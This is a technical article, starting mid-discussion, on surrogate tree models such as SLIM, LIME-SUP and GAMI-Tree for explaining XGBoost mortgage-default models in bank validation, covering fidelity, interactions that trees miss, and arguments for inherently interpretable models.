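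The team also measured interactions in the XGBoost model directly, using the H-statistic. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the part of two inputs' joint effect that a sum of separate effects can't reproduce. The H-statistic between delinquency and the loan-to-value ratio was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for delinquency and FICO and 0.08 for delinquency and the horizon. The same three inputs stand out under both methods, but a different one ranks first. This is probably because the standard H-statistic is relative to the size of the joint effect, which is large for FICO, while the split shares compare absolute changes.

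Because most borrowers were current, the effect curves for the whole portfolio looked almost the same as those for current borrowers. A validator who saw only the overall curves would have learned little about delinquent borrowers.

At the next level, the tree split delinquent borrowers by FICO score, with shares of 54% for the loan-to-value ratio and 20% for the horizon. It split current borrowers by loan-to-value ratio, with shares of 44% for FICO score and 33% for whether the loan ended with one large payment (a balloon loan). Splits further down improved the fit much less.

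Fidelity was 0.967 on the test loans. The mean squared gap between the surrogate and XGBoost was 0.033 on the log-odds scale, so a typical gap was about 0.18, enough to change a predicted default rate from 2% to 2.4%.

### Following one borrower to a leaf

Imagine a borrower who is behind on her payments, with a FICO score of 600 and a loan worth 95% of her home's value. The first split sends her to the delinquent side and the second to the group with low scores, where the pruned tree stops. Her predicted log-odds of default are then

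b₀ + h_FICO(600) + h_LTV(95) + h_horizon(…) + …

with one term for each remaining input. The analyst reads each term off a curve. In this leaf, the FICO curve falls as the score rises, and falls faster from around 570. Because the formula has no interactions, an increase from 560 to 600 lowers the predicted log-odds by the same amount at any loan-to-value ratio.

Hu and colleagues put the cut between low and high scores at 640 in one passage and at 610 in another. A borrower with a score of 600 is in the low-score branch either way, but a borrower with 625 is there only if the cut is at 640. If it is at 610, she goes to the high-score branch, which splits again at a loan-to-value ratio of about 88%. With a ratio of 95%, she would then end up in a different leaf, with different curves, than if the cut were at 640.

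In the low-score leaf, the most important inputs include the loan-to-value ratio, the horizon, FICO and the loan's interest-rate spread at origination. The spread seemed relatively unimportant in the XGBoost model as a whole. The tree first splits on delinquency, but delinquency has zero importance within this leaf because everyone in it is delinquent.

Only the curves for FICO, the loan-to-value ratio and the horizon clearly changed shape between leaves. The rest were mostly parallel, so a validator can check each of those effects once, instead of in every leaf, and concentrate on the three that differ.

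### Could the tree replace the model?

On the test loans, the tree and XGBoost had the same AUC, 0.805. On the training loans, XGBoost scored 0.851 and the tree 0.816, so XGBoost's advantage disappeared on new data. The two models may still rank some loans differently despite their equal test AUCs. A bank might reasonably ask whether it needs XGBoost at all, or whether it could fit the tree directly to the record of defaults.

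Hu and colleagues wrote that a single tree fitted to the actual outcomes would not predict as well. They argued that the black-box model's predictions contain less random noise, which makes a tree fitted to them more stable. This is plausible, especially for a yes-or-no outcome such as default, but they reported no test of it. A validator could easily test it by growing the same kind of tree twice, once on the predictions and once on the outcomes.

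Some of the same team later fit model-based trees directly to outcomes. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAMI-Tree, which adds up many small trees that each use only one or two inputs. The fitted model is a sum of single-input effects and two-way interactions, which a validator can plot and read without a surrogate.

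## What the surrogate can and cannot show in model validation

Most of the evidence for SLIM comes from the team that invented it. Two outside groups have since tested SLIM, both using the R version that Herbinger and colleagues wrote.

### The independent comparisons

In 2026, Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of explaining random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They used 11 simulations and 67 public datasets, 28 of which had a numerical outcome. On 23 of those 28, SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions, and a single linear formula beat it on three. SLIM also ranked best on average at predicting the actual outcomes. Its advantage over a linear formula was larger where the forest also did much better than the formula.

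A bank can't assume that result holds for its own models. Default is a yes-or-no outcome, and Mairhöfer and colleagues left SLIM out of all 39 classification datasets because the R code handles only numerical outcomes. A bank could get around this by fitting SLIM to the model's logits, as the Wells Fargo team did, but the comparison doesn't show how well that works. The forests were also simple, because a minimum node size of 10% of the training cases kept each tree small. A boosting model trained on a million mortgages would probably be harder to copy.

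SLIM also looks simpler in this comparison than it is. Mairhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a tree's complexity by its splits and didn't count the coefficients in the leaves. They capped SLIM at ten splits to save time, and it failed to produce some of the predictions on four datasets.

Their main warning is that a surrogate can match a forest's predictions while relying on different variables. In an extreme case, two inputs are identical and the black-box model uses only one. A ridge regression surrogate would give each input half the weight. It would have an R² of 1, but half of its explanation would concern an input that the model ignores. On the public datasets, the method that best matched the forests' choice of variables picked one representative tree from each forest, but it was comparatively poor at matching the forests' predictions for numerical outcomes.

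Herbinger and colleagues compared SLIM with three other model-based trees in 2023, using simulated data. Two of them, MOB and CTree, first use a statistical test to choose the input to split on, then look for a cut-off. In one simulation, the slope on one input depended on which of four subgroups a case belonged to. As a surrogate for an XGBoost model trained on these data, SLIM produced four leaves in all 100 runs. MOB and CTree tended to split on the input whose slope changed, rather than on the inputs that changed it, and needed many more leaves.

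SLIM did less well when an interaction was smooth, meaning that one input's slope changed gradually with another input. It then needed about 14 leaves on average, ranging from 8 to 17 across runs. The other methods needed about as many, but MOB and CTree trees varied less in size. Herbinger and colleagues also checked how often two trees of equal size from the same method agreed on whether a pair of cases belonged in the same leaf. MOB and CTree trees agreed more often than SLIM trees, mainly when the trees were small. Herbinger and colleagues recommended SLIM for finding subgroups and MOB or CTree for smooth interactions, though they suggested that a model without regions might suit smooth interactions better.

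Unstable splits are a practical problem for a validator. If a second sample of loans moves a split from a credit score of 610 to 640, the bank shouldn't treat either number as a property of its model. Growing the tree on several samples would show which splits are stable.

### Interactions that a tree handles badly

Smooth interactions take many leaves to approximate, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model predicts x₁·x₂, with both inputs independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The slope on x₂ is x₁, so it changes continuously as x₁ changes. If a tree splits x₁ into m equal slices and fits a main-effects formula in each, the best formula in a slice with midpoint c is c·x₂, which leaves an error of (x₁ − c)·x₂.

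Each slice is 2/m wide, so x₁ − c has a variance of 1/(3m²). Multiplying by the variance of x₂, which is 1/3, gives a mean squared error of 1/(9m²). The prediction itself has a variance of 1/9. Therefore

R² = 1 − 1/m²

This is 0.75 for two leaves, 0.94 for four and 0.98 for eight. Fitting curves in the leaves doesn't help, because the missing part is an interaction rather than curvature in a single variable.

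The same arithmetic explains one of Herbinger and colleagues' results. Their smooth simulation used x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, in which the interaction accounts for only 15% of the variance. With m leaves, R² should be 1 − 0.15/m², or 0.9625 for two leaves. Under their strictest stopping rule, SLIM averaged just over two leaves and had a test R² of 0.963.

That score looks excellent, but the surrogate misses a quarter of the interaction. If the tree splits on x₃ at zero, its two formulas give x₂ slopes of 2.5 and 5.5, whereas the slope in the true formula rises steadily from 1 to 7. A validator could easily mistake this gradual change for a difference between two kinds of borrower.

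The surrogate can do worse on a three-way interaction. Suppose the prediction is x₁·x₂·x₃, again with independent inputs between −1 and 1. Wherever the analyst cuts x₁, no input has a main effect on either side, because averaging over x₂ or x₃ gives zero. The same is true of cuts on x₂ and x₃. Cutting both x₁ and x₂ at zero would give four leaves and an R² of 0.56, but a greedy search evaluates one split at a time, finds no first split that improves the fit, and stops at the root.

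A validator would at least notice an R² of zero. If the same term made up 3% of the variance in a larger model, the surrogate could miss it and still have an R² of 0.97. The three-way term in the Wells Fargo simulation was easier to find because it was active only when two inputs were positive, so a single cut on one of them changed the average slope on the third.

### Fidelity in terms of loans

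The square root of the mean squared error measures how far the surrogate's prediction for a loan typically is from the model's, which R² does not. The SLIM mortgage tree had a mean squared error of 0.033, so its predictions typically differ from the model's by 0.18 logits, enough to multiply or divide the odds of default by about 1.2. The LIME-SUP-R tree for personal loans had an error of 0.143, which gives a typical difference of 0.38 logits and a factor of about 1.46.

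| Surrogate | Typical miss in logits | Typical miss in odds | Model's prediction when the surrogate predicts 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM, mortgages | 0.18 | about 20% | 1.7% to 2.4% |
| LIME-SUP-R, personal loans | 0.38 | about 46% | 1.4% to 2.9% |

The ranges in the last column cover a typical miss in either direction, but some loans fall outside them. A miss of this size might not matter to someone looking for broad patterns, but it would matter a great deal if the bank declined everyone above 2.5%.

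A surrogate can have a higher R² than another and still make larger errors. The 2018 mortgage tree had a higher R² than the 2020 one, 0.975 against 0.967, but its typical error was larger, at 0.21 logits. The predictions in the 2018 test were more spread out, so an error of the same size lowered R² less.

An average can also hide a small group of badly fitted loans. Suppose the surrogate misses by a full logit, or a factor of 2.7 in the odds, on 1% of mortgages. The overall mean squared error would be about 0.033 if the typical miss on the rest were about 0.15. In a test set of 333,000 loans, about 3,300 would have a seriously wrong explanation. Sorting the test loans by the size of the miss takes minutes and would show whether the worst ones have something in common.

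### Other gaps between the surrogate and the model

The surrogate's predictions can jump at leaf boundaries. Hu and colleagues conceded in 2020 that two nearly identical cases can get quite different predictions if they fall on opposite sides of a split. In the x₁·x₂ example with two leaves, when x₂ is 1, the surrogate's prediction jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 as x₁ crosses zero, while the model's passes smoothly through zero.

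If a surrogate shows a jump at a credit score of 610, the validator should check whether the model has the same jump before reporting it as a flaw. The jump may come from a split in the surrogate's tree, or it may be real, since boosting models also move in steps. Running the model on the same borrower with scores from 600 to 620 would show which it is. Hu and colleagues were working on formulas whose coefficients vary smoothly across the inputs, to avoid jumps created by the surrogate.

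The surrogate also leaves inputs out. The SLIM mortgage tree omitted 31 of the 50 inputs in the XGBoost model. Because the tree's fidelity is high, those 31 can't add much to the other 19 on average, but they could still matter for a small group of borrowers. For example, a validator checking the model for a proxy for race or sex can't rule out an input using a surrogate that omits it.

Correlated inputs make the explanation harder to trust even when the predictions match. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England simulated 50,000 cases with 50 inputs, where the outcome was a weighted sum plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model and used LIME, partial dependence plots and two other common methods to rank the inputs by importance. The rankings were almost perfect when the inputs were independent, but when the median correlation was only about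 0.2, agreement with the true ranking typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

Cickovic and Serafino didn't test SLIM, and they compared the explanations with the formula that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. A random forest may rely on a proxy for the true cause, and an explanation that identifies the proxy as important is then right about the model. But SLIM has no special protection against correlation. Ridge regression tends to spread an effect across correlated inputs, and LASSO may pick one of them almost arbitrarily.

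In the mortgage tree, the loan's interest-rate spread at origination was important in two leaves but relatively unimportant in XGBoost. The origination spread may matter more for those borrowers, or it may have picked up part of the effect of the current interest-rate spread, which was another input. The two importance measures also differ, so the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Changing only the origination spread for loans in those leaves and rerunning XGBoost on them would help.

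The fidelity score measures how closely the surrogate matches the model only on loans like those in the test set. Suppose the training data include unemployment rates up to 10%, and one leaf of the surrogate has a linear term that adds 0.1 logits per percentage point of unemployment. In a stress test with unemployment at 15%, that term adds 0.5 logits compared with 10%, which raises the predicted odds of default by 65%. A boosting model built from ordinary trees has no cut-offs above 10%, so it predicts the same risk at both rates. The surrogate would wrongly suggest that the model's predicted risk keeps rising as unemployment goes above 10%.

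### What a validator can infer

A surrogate can help a validator decide what to test. The first split in the mortgage tree suggests that the loan-to-value ratio affects delinquent borrowers differently from current ones. The validator can test this by taking a sample from each group, raising the ratio and rerunning XGBoost. Cickovic and Serafino recommend examining how a model's outputs respond to structured "what if" changes. If a leaf's curve shows predicted risk falling where lenders expect it to rise, the same check will show whether XGBoost behaves that way.

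A surrogate that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than one that does. The validator can check an odd curve against the model itself, but if the tree missed an interaction, the surrogate gives no sign that there is anything to check.

A high-fidelity surrogate also copies the model's wrong predictions, so high fidelity does not mean that the model is sound. In their 2024 paper, Sudjianto and Zhang advise banks to measure errors against outcomes separately for different segments. They note that a model might work well for credit scores between 600 and 750 but fail below 500 or above 800. The leaves of a SLIM tree could supply some of these segments, but banks would still need the default records to calculate the errors in each one.

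The surrogate is a poor basis for telling an applicant why the bank refused her. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give specific reasons. Sudjianto and Zhang cite a 2022 circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using an opaque algorithm did not excuse them from this requirement, and that they had to make sure any after-the-fact explanation was accurate. Suppose the surrogate attributes 0.25 logits of an applicant's extra risk to her credit score and 0.20 to her loan-to-value ratio. With a typical error of 0.18 logits, the loan-to-value ratio could actually matter more, or the main reason could be an input that the surrogate left out.

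### If the surrogate is good enough, why keep the model?

If a surrogate predicts defaults as well as the black-box model, the bank could use it instead. A surrogate that predicts worse has missed something that matters, so the validator has less reason to trust it as an explanation of the model.

The mortgage tree is an example of the first case, and the bike-rental tree is an example of the second. On the test loans, the mortgage tree matched XGBoost's AUC and its log-loss, a measure that penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general case against black boxes in a 2026 keynote. According to INFORMS (2026), which hosted the conference, she argued that many models often predict equally well on real problems, so people can choose one they can read.

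One reply is that a surrogate can be useful without being good enough to replace the model. The bike-rental tree predicted less accurately than XGBoost but still showed why the working-day plot was flat. A validator who uses the tree to choose tests, then runs them on the model, doesn't have to assume the tree's explanation is correct.

The surrogate can also serve as a benchmark. Sudjianto and Zhang want banks to compare complex models with simpler ones, to check that the added complexity improves the predictions. If a SLIM tree has the same test AUC as XGBoost, the developers have to explain what XGBoost adds. This is a persuasive argument for using the surrogate in validation, but it gives the bank no reason to keep a black-box model when a readable one performs as well.

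### Sudjianto's move towards readable models

In 2018, Sudjianto co-authored both the LIME-SUP paper and a paper on neural networks designed to be readable. The 2020 paper on SLIM placed the method in the tradition of model distillation. By 2021, he was arguing publicly that banks should generally prefer models that need no separate explanation.

In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) wrote that black-box models with separate explanations "can be more difficult to defend under regulatory scrutiny." They also argued that no single explanation method could work for every model. They proposed restricting a model's structure during training instead, for instance by limiting the number of inputs or requiring smooth effects.

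One of Sudjianto and Zhang's examples, SIMTree, looks much like SLIM. It splits the data with a tree and, in each leaf, fits a formula that passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a curve. But SIMTree is the predictive model itself, not a surrogate for a black box, so there is no fidelity to measure. Sudjianto and Zhang gave it four stars out of four for how easily a person can understand one region, but only two and a half for the model as a whole. These ratings are their own judgments, but they also fit SLIM, whose main weakness is that a large tree is hard to read even when each leaf is easy.

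They also split a small neural network that predicts mortgage default into the regions where it behaves as an exact linear formula. There were 62 regions, 14 of which held a single case or only one kind of outcome. They merged the regions into three and refitted the formulas, and the simplified model had a test AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.832 for the original network. They could therefore use the simplified model in place of the network, which avoids the dilemma.

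Sudjianto made a more balanced case in a July 2021 podcast, the Institute of International Finance's *FRT Episode 103*. According to its summary, he explained how after-the-fact explanation and built-in explainability suit different applications. He was more definite about lending in FinRegLab's podcast *Agus Sudjianto/Scott Zoldi*, subtitled "the Case for Interpretable Models in Credit Underwriting", where he appeared with Scott Zoldi of the credit-scoring company FICO.

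By 2024, Sudjianto and Zhang were warning that after-the-fact tools such as LIME are approximations and "may not accurately explain the model." The same objection applies to SLIM, although a validator can measure how closely a SLIM tree matches the model across a whole portfolio.

Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, showed how to interpret some boosting models exactly. If each tree has at most two levels of splits, each leaf depends on at most two inputs. Adding up all the leaves that use the same inputs turns hundreds of trees into one curve per input and one heat map per pair. Together, the curves and heat maps add up to the original model. The method becomes impractical for deep trees, and Yang and colleagues stopped at three levels. A bank willing to keep its trees that shallow could keep using gradient boosting without a surrogate.

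Sudjianto has continued to work on validation tools. An undated page from the software vendor Solytics Partners, *Unlock Speed, Scale, and Depth in AI/ML Analytics*, lists him as a senior advisor and promotes MoDeVa, a model-building and validation toolkit that also emphasises interpretability.

### Model-based trees return in GAMI-Tree

The type of tree used in SLIM also proved useful outside surrogate models. Hu and colleagues, this time without Sudjianto, introduced the boosting model GAMI-Tree in 2022. It is built from two kinds of small model-based tree. One splits on an input and fits a line to that input, which captures a curved main effect. The other splits on one input and fits a line or spline to a different one, which captures an interaction.

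The program first fits the main effects. To find interactions, it then grows two small trees for every pair of inputs on what the main effects leave unexplained, swapping which input splits the data and which one is used in the formula. It keeps the ten pairs that reduce the error most, boosts trees on those, and then returns to the main effects. By default it runs up to five rounds, so a later round can pick up a pair that an earlier one missed. A final step moves any main effect contained in an interaction back into the main-effect terms, which makes the plots easier to interpret.

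Like SLIM, GAMI-Tree treats a split that changes another input's slope as a sign of an interaction. But it adds up many small trees instead of relying on one, so it can fit a smooth interaction without anyone having to read 14 separate formulas.

Hu and colleagues tested GAMI-Tree on a million mortgage records with 44 inputs, predicting whether a loan would run into serious trouble. GAMI-Tree had a test AUC of 0.858, and XGBoost had 0.857. On the training data, XGBoost led 0.906 to 0.869, so most of its extra fit didn't carry over to new loans. The strongest interactions in GAMI-Tree included those between credit score and loan-to-value ratio, and between prediction horizon and early delinquency.

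GAMI-Tree can't represent the x₁·x₂·x₃ example either, because it only models interactions between pairs of variables. But when the bank uses GAMI-Tree to make its predictions, those predictions also lack the three-way interaction, and the omission shows up as error against real defaults. With a surrogate, the validator may read an explanation that leaves out the interaction while the black-box model still uses it to score borrowers.
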